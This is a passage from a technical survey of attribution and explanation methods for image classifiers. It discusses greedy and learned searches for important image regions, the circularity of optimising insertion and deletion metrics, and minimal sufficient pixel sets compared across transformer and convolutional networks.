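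On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best method depended on the order in which patches were removed. When the least important patches were removed first, Vision DiffMask preserved the predictions best, with an area under the KL curve of 17.4, compared with 26.1 for rollout. When the most important patches were removed first, a relevance-propagation method by Chefer and colleagues disrupted the predictions more, with an area of 50.5, compared with 39.3 for Vision DiffMask. Vision DiffMask assigns patches values close to 0 or 1, so it separates the patches it keeps from the rest but barely ranks the patches within each group.

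Because the gates take deep tokens as input, they could encode the class in the pattern of visible patches, as other learned masks can. The KL constraint can't detect this, because a mask that encodes the class also preserves the prediction.

### Greedy search and submodularity

Greedy search needs no training. It starts with no regions, tries adding each one, keeps the best and repeats until it has ranked them all. Chen and colleagues introduced the approach to image attribution in the first version of *Less is More* (2024), with a set function made of four parts:

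- Consistency: how similar the network's features for the selected regions alone are to the features of the target class.
- Collaboration: one minus the same similarity when the selected regions are missing and the rest are visible.
- Confidence: how certain the network is about the selected regions.
- Effectiveness: how much the selected regions differ from one another, which discourages near-duplicates.

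The first two parts resemble insertion and deletion, measured on features. The 2024 version weighted all four parts equally and built its regions from an existing attribution map by grouping patches of similar rank. On two face datasets and one bird dataset, regrouping and reordering HSIC's patches this way lowered HSIC's deletion score by 1.0% to 8.4%.

Greedy search can go wrong, since each choice limits the later ones. A classical theorem limits the damage if the function $F$ has two properties. It must be monotone, meaning that adding a region never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already present:

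$$F(S_a\cup\{\alpha\}) - F(S_a) \ \ge\ F(S_b\cup\{\alpha\}) - F(S_b) \qquad\text{whenever } S_a\subseteq S_b,\ \alpha\notin S_b.$$

If $F$ is also zero for the empty set, the greedy choice of $k$ regions reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. To prove this, let $g$ be the gap between the current value and the optimum. Because $F$ is monotone, adding all $k$ regions of the optimal set would close the gap. Because $F$ is submodular, their separate gains add up to at least $g$, so at least one of them adds at least $g/k$. Each greedy step therefore shrinks the gap to at most $1-1/k$ of its size, and after $k$ steps at most $(1-1/k)^k \le 1/e$ of the initial gap remains.

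Redundant regions satisfy this condition, but complementary regions violate it. Suppose an empty image scores 0.1. If either A or B is enough for a score of 0.9, A adds 0.8 to the empty image and nothing once B is visible. If the classifier needs both, A adds nothing to the empty image and 0.8 once B is visible. In that second case, if a third region, C, adds 0.05 by itself, a greedy search for two regions by class score alone picks C first, gains nothing from adding either A or B, and ends at 0.15, although A and B together would score 0.9.

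Adding the deletion side helps in this case. *PhaseWin* writes the usual two-sided objective as

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U\setminus X),$$

where $G$ is the network's response to a set of visible regions. Hiding A alone destroys a prediction that needs both, so A now gets credit at the first step. With the class score as $G$, A and B each add 0.8 to $F$ whether the classifier needs both or either is enough.

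But this objective can't provide the guarantee. *PhaseWin* reports that it is submodular only in the degenerate case where each region adds the same amount regardless of which others are already in the set. This is because $F(X) + F(U\setminus X) = 2G(U)$ for any set $X$, so a region adds exactly as much to an empty set as to a set containing all the others. Submodularity requires that a region's gain never rise as the set grows, so if the first and last gains are equal, all the gains in between must be the same. The theorem would then apply only where the regions don't interact, and in that case scoring them one by one would give the best order anyway.

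The two-sided objective can still miss influential regions. Suppose the score is 0.9 if A and B are both visible or if D and E are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Showing only one of these four regions leaves the score at 0.1, and hiding only one leaves it at 0.9. Greedy search therefore has no basis for choosing any of them first, and if C had a small independent effect, it would choose C.

Chen and colleagues originally proved submodularity by assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation, which excludes distracting regions that lower the score. In the current version of their method, LIMA, they no longer assume submodularity or monotonicity, because regions of a real image can be redundant, complementary or distracting. They justify the search by its results. They also counted the steps at which adding one region changed the response by more than 0.5, using 1,000 correctly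 classified images and three models. Such jumps were more common in the models with more parameters or more pretraining. A jump may come from one strong region, so the count is only indirect evidence of interactions between regions.

### The cost of a greedy ranking

Ranking 50 regions takes 50 evaluations at the first step, 49 at the second and so on, or

$$50 + 49 + \dots + 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 50\times 51 = 1{,}275$$

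evaluations in total. A two-sided objective runs the classifier twice per evaluation, once with the candidate set visible and once with it hidden, for a total of 2,550 runs. In practice the number can be lower. *PhaseWin* reports an average of 1,736 runs for greedy search with 50 regions, probably because the segmentation algorithm often returns fewer regions than requested. With all 196 patches, the same calculation gives 38,612 runs, which is why most searches work on superpixels.

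LIMA reduces the number of evaluations by filling the ranking from both ends. After choosing the best region at each step, it takes the eight regions that scored worst, tests which of them adds least to the regions already at the bottom, and puts that one there too. For 49 regions, this cuts the number of evaluations from 1,225 to 805 and the number of model runs from about 2,500 to at most 1,660.

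### Metric-Driven Attributions

In *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) ask why researchers don't generate maps using the same metrics they use to evaluate them. Their method, MDA, ranks individual patches in two stages.

1. Start from a blurred image and repeatedly restore the patch that raises the class score most, until the score reaches 90% of its original value. For ViT-B/16, this took 48 of the 196 patches on average.
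2. Start again from a black image and repeatedly add the remaining patch that gives the lowest score. This produces an order from least to most important, which MDA reverses and places after the patches from the first stage.

The second stage works backwards because redundancy would give a forward search for the most damaging deletion little to go on.

MDA then sets the size of each patch's attribution. Walker and colleagues use magnitude-aligned scoring, which compares the class score at each step with the share of the total attribution restored so far. In an ideal map, the two match at every step, so each patch's attribution equals the rise in the class score at its own step. Since the insertion and deletion curves differ, MDA flips the deletion curve and averages it with the insertion curve.

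The resulting rises may not match the ranking. Suppose the average curve for three patches is 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1. The rises are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, which would move the third patch ahead of the second. MDA therefore solves a quadratic program to find the closest curve whose rises never increase. In this example, that curve is 0, 0.52, 0.76, 1, with rises of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. A final adjustment breaks the tie in favour of the earlier patch.

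To limit the number of runs, MDA starts from an existing attention-and-gradient map and tests only 28 candidates at each step. It still needs roughly 5,500 runs per image.

### Faster search and better starting points

PhaseWin avoids rescoring every region after every choice. Each of its phases has four steps:

1. Score all the remaining regions once and select the best, whose gain becomes the reference.
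2. Put regions with a gain close to the reference into a pool, discard those with a very small gain and leave the others for the next phase.
3. Recompute gains only for the leading candidates in the pool, and add them to the ranking one at a time.
4. End the phase when the recomputed gains fall too far below the reference.

With a fixed number of phases, the computation grows in proportion to the number of regions, not to its square. *PhaseWin* also proves that the result comes close to that of greedy search if the regions fall into blocks, the first visible region of a block contributes most of that block's value, and adding a region never lowers the objective, a condition that a distracting region violates.

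Greedy search and PhaseWin both build their sets one region at a time, so neither is guaranteed to find the best set of a given size. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that searches for whole sets. TRACE gives every region a weight and draws many random masks that each show exactly $k$ regions, favouring regions with higher weights. It then scores the masks, raises the weights of regions that appear often in the best ones, and repeats. It returns the best mask found in any round. In the example with two sufficient pairs, two of the ten possible pairs score 0.9, so random draws would soon find one.

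TRACE's mask can serve as an explanation on its own, or greedy search can start from it to rank the other regions. The user must choose $k$ in advance, and results vary slightly from run to run.

### Learning to rank

MDA and the region searches start afresh with each image. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an explainer, AHA, to produce in one pass maps with good insertion and deletion scores. Ordinary training can't optimise these scores because they depend on the order of the regions, which either stays the same or changes abruptly when an attribution value changes slightly.

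Schinagl and colleagues replace the sorting step with a gradual version. For regions with attribution values $a_i$ and target values $p_j$ for the ranks, evenly spaced from 1 downwards, they compute

$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2.$$

The method adds random noise to the entries of a table, divides them by a temperature $\tau$, exponentiates them, and then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to one. Each entry of the resulting table is the degree to which a particular region holds a particular rank. Adding up each region's entries for the first $k$ ranks gives a soft mask of the top $k$ regions.

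With two regions, target values of 1 and 0.5, $\tau = 0.1$ and no noise, attribution values of 0.9 and 0.2 give the first region a 97% share of the top rank. Attribution values of 0.6 and 0.5 give it only 62%, so the mask partly shows both regions. Because the share changes smoothly with the attribution values, training can backpropagate gradients of the class score through the frozen classifier to the explainer.

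The explainer can also adapt to a single image by taking a few more training steps on it. The table gives ImageNet scores for AHA with three such steps and for the other searches. The last column lists insertion, deletion and compute, where reported, for a competitor in the same tests. The tests differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Transformer | Insertion | Deletion | Cost per image | Competitor |
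|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | ViT-L | 0.741 | 0.099 | 1,660 runs, 17 s | RISE: 0.618, 0.195, 500 runs, 4.3 s |
| MDA | ViT-B/16 | 0.856 | 0.232 | 13.3 s | TIS: 0.761, 0.196 |
| PhaseWin | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 runs | Greedy: 0.824, 0.139, 1,736 runs |
| TRACE, then greedy | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.868 | – | Fewer runs than greedy | Greedy: 0.843 |
| AHA, three steps | ViT-B/16 | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.55 s | TIS: 0.638, 0.142, 1.17 s |

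PhaseWin halves the number of runs, but its scores are worse by 0.025 on insertion and 0.024 on deletion. LIMA's gains over RISE are much larger than these differences, but it used more than three times as many runs as RISE. Without the extra steps, AHA takes only 0.016 seconds per image and scores 0.611 on insertion and 0.138 on deletion. That time excludes training, which each new classifier requires.

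### The circularity objection

A method that optimises deletion and insertion scores is bound to do well on them. Greedy search, for example, chooses each region to maximise the next point on a curve much like the insertion curve. Its insertion score therefore shows how well the search worked, but isn't independent evidence that the map describes how the classifier reached its decision.

The objection doesn't apply to every claim based on a search. If a search finds ten regions that give a score of 0.9 with everything else black, those regions are sufficient under that removal method, however the search found them. More evidence is needed to show that the classifier relied on these regions in the original photograph, because a classifier may have several sufficient sets, and a search returns the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to the black surroundings. The objection is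 strongest for comparisons between methods, since LIMA and RISE are evaluated with the same test but only LIMA optimises something close to it.

Several results suggest that the gains are partly specific to the test being optimised. MDA searches with a blurred baseline for insertion and a black one for deletion, the same baselines that Walker and colleagues use in their tests. Schinagl and colleagues retested MDA on ViT-B/16 and averaged each score over black, mean-coloured and blurred baselines. MDA scored 0.611 on insertion, below TIS at 0.638, although it had beaten TIS by 0.095 in the original tests. Its deletion score was also worse, at 0.156 compared with 0.142 for TIS.

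TRACE shows a similar pattern on convolutional networks. By default, it scores a set of regions only by how well the set preserves the prediction. Starting greedy search from its mask raised the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.685 on a convolutional version of CLIP, but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072. On ResNet-101, the insertion score rose from 0.841 to 0.848, while the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142.

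The searches' advantage also shrinks on μ-fidelity, which they don't optimise. This metric is a form of faithfulness correlation that uses the sizes of the attributions. On CLIP ViT-L, LIMA scored 0.333, barely ahead of RISE at 0.324, although its insertion score was 0.744 against 0.535. In *PhaseWin*'s tests on CLIP ViT-L/14, plain gradients had a higher μ-fidelity than greedy search, 0.188 against 0.174, despite an insertion score of only 0.440. A search produces an order and has to derive the sizes afterwards, which may lower its μ-fidelity.

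### Pathway rerouting

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examine what happens inside a network when an optimiser pursues the insertion score without restraint. Their optimiser, EQO, adjusts a soft mask $\alpha_q$ for each of several fractions $q$ of the image to be replaced. Every pixel has its own value between 0, which shows a reference image $R$, and 1, which shows the original image $x$. For each fraction, EQO minimises

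$$-f\big(\alpha_q\odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_q[p] - (1-q)\,|\mathcal{P}|\Big|,$$

where $f$ is the raw class score and $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of pixels. The second term keeps the visible area at the required size. EQO also makes each smaller mask fit inside the next larger one, so that the average of the masks gives a single ranking of the pixels.

EQO had the highest insertion scores on every network they tested, but its maps were noisy and broken into fragments. To find out how the masked images produced such scores, Zhang and McMillan ran a test on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50:

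1. Run the network on the unaltered photograph and look at the last block of features before the classification layer.
2. Switch off the feature channel whose loss lowers the class probability most, and repeat until the probability is less than half its original value.
3. Keep these channels switched off and measure the map's insertion score again.

The ratio $\rho$ is the new insertion score divided by the original one. For unconstrained EQO, it was about 0.79 to 0.82. Removing the channels therefore lowered the optimised insertion score by only about a fifth, although it cut the photograph's own class probability by more than half. The masked images' insertion score came largely from other features, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

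The vision transformer DeiT-Small showed the same failure in a different test. Zhang and McMillan gave EQO an all-black input, which contains no evidence for any class, and the optimisation still produced the target prediction. The formula suggests that the pattern of the mask itself can produce this prediction. No mask can change a black $x$ if $R$ is also black, but with any other reference, a mask with free values at every pixel can create a pattern. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 such values, and the optimiser can tune them to exploit the network's weaknesses, much as an adversarial attack does.

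Their remedy, ClipGrad, compares the network's activations for the masked image with those for the intact one. As the gradient passes back through each layer, ClipGrad zeroes any component that would move an activation further from its value on the intact image. For example, if a unit's activation is 2 for the intact image and 3 for the masked one, ClipGrad blocks a change that would raise it to 3.2 but allows one that would lower it. ClipGrad doesn't change the forward pass or the network's weights. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the intact image, and it keeps more of EQO's insertion score.

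ClipGrad suppressed the rerouting on both kinds of network. Similar activations are weak evidence of this on their own, because ClipGrad directly enforces that similarity. The channel test and a version of it that intervenes on the transformer's patch tokens provide more independent evidence, and both support the result. But masking a photograph always changes some activations, and a network that can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail may use different features for each. Zhang and McMillan therefore treat changes from the original activations as harmful only if the output no longer depends on the original features, or if a prediction arises without any image content.

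### Restricting the search and checking other outcomes

Most searches are far more constrained than EQO. Greedy search, PhaseWin and TRACE choose among about 50 or 64 connected pieces of the photograph and either show or hide each one. They can't blend pixels or draw fine patterns. If the photograph and the baseline were both all black, every mask would give the same black image. EQO's behaviour therefore doesn't establish that a search over superpixels reroutes a prediction to the same extent.

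Schinagl and colleagues take similar precautions because they expect pixel-level optimisation to exploit weaknesses of the particular network. During training, AHA ranks whole cells of a grid whose size and position change at random, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks. Its final maps still have a value for every pixel, so the restriction applies more to training than to the result.

Restricting a search to real regions reduces the problem but does not remove it. A search that maximises the class score is still likely to select a mask whose outline suggests the class, like the goldfish mask in the tests of ViT-CX. Missingness bias poses the same risk, because the search compares hundreds of partly hidden images and favours those in which the replacement colour happens to raise the score.

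Researchers who developed these search methods also report tests that the methods didn't optimise, though some closely resemble the ones they did. Walker and colleagues removed patches and measured accuracy instead of the class score. On ViT-B/32, with the most important patches removed first, MDA's area under the accuracy curve was 0.122, against 0.124 for the best competitor. With the least important removed first, it was 0.789 against 0.741. Success on this test is not surprising, because it repeats the deletion procedure with a different output. MDA's maps also overlapped more with outlines of the objects (0.702 against 0.653), but overlap measures plausibility, and Walker and colleagues chose the map's density setting to suit the test.

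To evaluate AHA, Schinagl and colleagues multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the class score fell. On ViT-B/16, the average drop was 12.5% for AHA with three extra steps and 11.2% for TIS, which optimises neither insertion nor deletion. On ViT-B/32, the drop was smaller for AHA (7.8%) than for TIS (9.7%). They acknowledge that insertion and deletion are proxies for explanation quality and depend on the choice of reference image.

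Searches can also be checked by using them to correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues look for a region of a misclassified photograph that, shown alone, makes the network predict the right class. The hidden remainder is then a candidate cause of the error. Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to wrong answers from two models about whether an object was in a picture. Showing only the regions in a single mask corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. A corrected answer is a more concrete outcome than an area under a curve. But the search must be given the right answer and selects a mask that makes it more probable, so the correction rate is again close to what the search optimises. A correction shows that such a mask exists, but it doesn't show that the hidden regions caused the mistake.

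A stricter check would test the regions under different conditions from those used to find them. An experimenter could search by blacking out pixels and test by dropping tokens, or could switch off the features that supported the original prediction, as Zhang and McMillan do. If a set remains sufficient under several removal methods, its score is less likely to depend on one of them. Sufficiency alone is enough for some purposes, such as comparing the minimal sufficient sets of different architectures.

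## What sufficient regions show about how transformers and convolutional networks classify

A minimal sufficient set is a set of regions that preserves the prediction by itself and contains no smaller set that does. If $v(S)$ is again the class score for a set $S$ of visible regions, and $\tau$ is the lowest score that counts as preserving the prediction, $S$ must satisfy

$$v(S) \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(T) < \tau \ \text{ for every smaller set } T \subset S.$$

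In the three-patch classifier, either A or B is enough. If $\tau$ is 90% of the full image's score, the classifier has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. The set $\{A, B\}$ is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal.

A single attribution map doesn't show this "or". Shapley values, for example, are the same for a classifier that needs either patch and one that needs both, although the second classifier's only minimal sufficient set is $\{A, B\}$. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the same situation in real photographs. Sometimes a small patch was enough for a convolutional network to recognise an object, yet removing that patch didn't reduce the network's confidence, so the rest of the image must have contained other sufficient evidence.

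### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler (2025) distinguish three kinds of explanation in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A sufficient set keeps the original class when everything else is hidden. A necessary set changes the class when it alone is hidden. A complete set does both. Each must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set has the same property.

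| Classifier | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |
| Both A and B are needed | $\{A, B\}$ | $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |

Both classifiers have the same complete set, so, like an attribution map, it does not show the "or". The two can be distinguished only by their sufficient sets or their necessary sets.

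Revealing more of an image to a real classifier can change a correct class back to a wrong one. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels, but revealing at most 20 more changed the prediction to a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the prediction was "ladybug" again. A set that is sufficient against a blank background may therefore not be sufficient when other parts of the image are visible. If revealing more of an image never had this effect, every sufficient set would share at least one region with every necessary set. If they didn't overlap, hiding the necessary set would leave the sufficient set fully visible, and the class would stay the same.

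A sufficient set can also preserve the predicted class with almost none of the original confidence. ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient set kept that label with a confidence of 0.04, which was still the highest among 1,000 classes. The complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and hiding it changed the label to "toilet seat". Restoring the original confidence required 82% of the image.

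Finding a minimal sufficient set of pixels is computationally intractable, so researchers approximate it, and the size of the set they find depends on the method. Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels with several methods and revealed them in ranked order until the network predicted the original class again. Across three networks and three datasets, this took about 4% of the image with their own ranking method, ReX, and about 14% with LIME.

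### Counting sufficient sets in 13 networks

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a four-step search for minimal sufficient sets.

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each the size of four patches, and blur the hidden cells.
2. Build up sets of visible cells, keeping the five most promising candidates at each stage. This is a beam search, a wider form of greedy search. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which introduced the method, an attribution map guides the choice of cells to add.
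3. Record a set when its class probability reaches 90% of the full image's and no smaller set inside it does.
4. Remove cells from each recorded set one at a time, and count the subsets that still reach at least 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of the original probability. Jiang and colleagues call these subsets sub-explanations.

The last step measures how gradually the evidence builds up. Suppose a sufficient set has four cells and each adds 0.225 to the score, for a total of 0.9. Any three cells give 75% of the original score and any two give 50%, so the six pairs and four triples make ten sub-explanations at the 50% level. If the network needs all four cells and otherwise gives 0.1, the set has no sub-explanations at that level. Jiang and colleagues call the first behaviour compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it can make a confident prediction from any of several small sets.

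| Network | Type | Sufficient sets per image | Cells per set | Sub-explanations, 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Newer convolutional design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
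| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer with a convolutional teacher | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Transformer with a convolutional teacher | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Swin-T and DeiT-S combine many parts, and their confidence falls only gradually when some are lost. ResNet50-C2 and the distilled transformers can use more alternative sets of cells, each smaller, but their confidence falls quickly when a cell is missing. ConvNeXt-T has both many small sufficient sets and thousands of sub-explanations. These differences don't consistently follow the split between attention and convolution. The older ResNet50 isn't especially disjunctive, since it has fewer sufficient sets than any of the transformers.

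The number of sub-explanations needs careful reading because it grows very fast with set size. A set of six cells has 62 smaller non-empty subsets, and a set of eight has 254. If all of ConvNeXt-T's 10.3 sets had six cells, they could contain at most about 640 sub-explanations, far fewer than the average of 5,360. That average must come largely from a minority of images with much larger sets, unless the procedure counts some subsets more than once. The share of subsets that remain above 50% would be a fairer measure than the count.

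### Normalization, distillation and the choice of blur

Jiang and colleagues then changed one design element at a time. Reducing the area that each layer combines cut the number of sub-explanations by about 40%, to 3,090 for ConvNeXt-T and 4,276 for Swin-T. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization in these reduced networks cut the number by a further 78% in both, to 673 and 943 respectively.

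Layer normalization rescales a network's internal features relative to each other within one image, while batch normalization rescales each feature separately across many images. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few large features dominate the prediction, so losing the part of the image behind one of them weakens the prediction a lot. The strongest features were more dominant in the networks with batch normalization, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether this dominance causes the effect. Group normalization, which also compares features within an image, kept the number of sub-explanations high.

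The number and size of the sets can't easily explain this result. The reduced ConvNeXt-T had 9.31 sets per image with either type of normalization, and the average set had 6.56 cells with layer normalization and 6.50 with batch normalization. Yet far fewer subsets of these sets kept half the confidence with batch normalization.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's predictions. With a convolutional teacher, DeiT-S went from 2,408 sub-explanations to 468, and PiT-S, another transformer, went from 3,862 to 334. Both networks remained transformers, so how a network combines evidence depends on what it learns as well as on its architecture. The difference for DeiT-S also appeared across three training runs, which averaged 3,731 sub-explanations (standard deviation 1,257) without distillation and 432 (standard deviation 65) with it.

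These numbers also depend on what covers the hidden cells. When Jiang and colleagues used grey instead of blur, the number of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T still had almost six times as many as ResNet50, down from 24 times with blur. Swin-T's sets shrank from 8.0 to 7.0 cells while ResNet50's grew from 7.3 to 7.7, so the finding that Swin-T needs more of the image for a confident prediction holds only with blur.

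Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also criticize the 90% threshold, because a set can pass a relative threshold even if the network would assign it to another class. For the sufficient sets, this can happen only if the original probability is about 0.56 or lower, since 90% of anything higher is more than one half and no other class can be ahead. If the original probability is 0.3, for example, a set needs only 0.27 to pass, and another class could have 0.6. The objection is stronger for sub-explanations at the 50% level, since half of any probability is at most 0.5. Requiring the original class to come first avoids this problem but accepts sets with very low confidence, such as the washbasin's at 0.04.

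### Alternative evidence and accuracy

A network with several sufficient sets may still classify an object correctly when part of it is hidden, because another set may remain visible. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) counts sufficient sets that share no pixels. Its method finds one sufficient set, removes it from the image and repeats the search on the remainder, until the network no longer predicts the original class from what is left.

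Among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of those with one such set, 80.8% of those with two, 90.5% of those with five and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Networks with more sets on average were also more accurate, across a group that included both convolutional networks and transformers.

The relation doesn't prove that alternative evidence causes accuracy, because an easy photograph may produce both a correct prediction and many sufficient sets. Among photographs that ResNet-101 labelled "pizza", those with more than five sufficient sets showed typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with only one showed unusual pizzas or something else.

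### Testing one network on another's regions

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether different networks can use the same regions. They made an attribution map for one network with iGOS++, a method that optimises a mask. They then used the map's ranking to measure a second network's insertion score. To compare networks with different levels of confidence, they rescaled each score $s$:

$$\bar s = \frac{s-b}{t-b},$$

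where $t$ is the second network's average confidence on intact images and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. A value of 1 means that the average score during insertion equals the confidence on intact images.

| Network tested | Map from ResNet50 | Map from ConvNeXt-T | Map from Swin-T | Map from DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
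| Swin-T | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 |

Every network does best with its own map, but the regions chosen for another network still give at least 0.719. The networks can therefore use much of the same evidence. Part of the advantage of a network's own map probably comes from the optimisation, which can exploit peculiarities of the network it runs on.

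In the table, DeiT-S scores 0.854 with ResNet50's regions, while ResNet50 scores only 0.758 with DeiT-S's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, mostly a subset of those that newer networks use. But ResNet50 also performs worse on partly hidden images in general, which would lower its score with any other network's map.

Plotting the networks by similarity also produced separate clusters for older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXt variants, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers. Individual scores don't always follow this grouping; for example, Swin-T does better with ResNet50's map than with the map from DeiT-S, which is also a transformer. Averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ResNet50-C2 gave an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three, so their errors differ to some extent.

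### The size and position of pixel sets in 15 models

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared larger and more recent models, using sets of pixels instead of grid cells. It tested three models from each of five families on 1,000 ImageNet images. One family, EVA, consists of vision transformers with extensive pre-training, and the largest EVA model tested has about a billion parameters.

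ReX first divides an image into four parts, sets different combinations of them to zero and checks which combinations keep the original class. It gives more credit to parts that appear in successful combinations, divides those parts further and repeats the process from 20 different starting divisions. It then reveals the pixels in order of their credit until the model predicts the original class again.

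| Family | Type | Average set, % of image | Accuracy on 500 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | Convolutional | 5.0–8.1 | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | Transformer | 5.4–7.0 | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | Transformer | 9.9–15.6 | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 13.4–14.4 | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | Convolutional | 23.0–25.0 | 80.0–84.0% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and EVA, a transformer, have much smaller sufficient pixel sets than the other models. The set sizes for ViT and ResNet overlap. Architecture type therefore doesn't determine how many pixels a model needs, and the model families also differ in size and pre-training data.

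Kelly and colleagues suggest that the smallest sets may indicate overfitting. However, the models with these sets are among the most accurate on images outside their training data, which counts against overfitting in the usual sense, though the models may still depend on narrow cues. Kelly and colleagues also consider another explanation, that these models handle mostly blank images better. In that case, Inception's sets would be large because it is sensitive to the blank area.

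Kelly and colleagues compared pairs of sets using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Taking the best model from each family, they found the most overlap between ConvNeXt and ViT (0.304) and the least between EVA and Inception (0.141). Differences in set size limit these values. Even if an EVA set covering 5.4% of an image lay entirely inside an Inception set covering 23%, the coefficient would be only 0.38.

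Their measure of position, the Hausdorff distance, has a similar problem. It is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Inception's average distance was about 139 from both EVA and ConvNeXt, compared with 99.5 between EVA and ConvNeXt. But a large set can have a large Hausdorff distance from a small set inside it, so these results don't prove that Inception uses a different part of the object.

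Misclassified images had larger sets in all 15 models. After accounting for differences between the models, the increase was 2.6% of the image's area. This may be because evidence for the wrong class has to outweigh strong evidence for the right one. Kelly and colleagues propose using unusual set sizes as a warning sign, but this increase is small compared with the differences between models.

### Different masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny

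Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced a method called SEAMS, which optimises a soft mask so that a chosen output of the network stays the same. The output can be the class probability, the final summary vector (the class token in ViT) or all the patch tokens. If $g$ is this output, $x$ is the original image and $\tilde x$ is the partly hidden one, SEAMS minimises

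$$\|g(\tilde x) - g(x)\|^2 + \lambda\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much of the image stays visible and $\lambda$ is the penalty for using more of it. The method fills the hidden parts with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. It also shifts, rotates and recolours the partly hidden image during optimisation, which makes it harder for the mask to depend on an exact pattern of pixels.

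When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the optimisation on the same network with different random seeds, the masks correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. Masks from ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33, and their shared area was less than 13% of their combined area. Yet masks based on class probability had almost the same deletion scores on the two networks (0.257 and 0.258) and fairly similar insertion scores (0.822 and 0.775).

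These results show that the selected regions differ, but they don't show that attention or convolution causes the difference. The random seeds changed only the mask optimisation, not the network training, so two separately trained copies of ViT-S/16 might also have different masks.

Low overlap is also compatible with the high scores that Jiang and colleagues found when they tested one network on another's regions. Suppose two networks both follow the "A or B" rule. A search might return A for one and B for the other, with no overlap, even though each network could recognise the class from either patch. SEAMS returns one mask for each chosen output, so it can't rule out such shared alternatives.

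Trędowicz and colleagues state that their masks are sufficient only in combination with what fills the hidden parts. They partly tested this dependence by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling the rest by noisy interpolation. The average class probability was 74.2% for ViT-B/16 and 76.3% for DeiT-III-B/16, so the selected pixels often remained informative when the filling changed.

### Overinterpretation

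A search for the smallest sufficient set may find pixels that no person would recognise as evidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in convolutional networks in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say a model overinterprets when it is strongly confident in a class based on regions with no meaningful content.

For small CIFAR-10 photographs, one study repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal least reduced the classifier's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, remained. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of full images. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10.1%, about chance. Four people who saw the selected pixels were right only 19.2% of the time on average.

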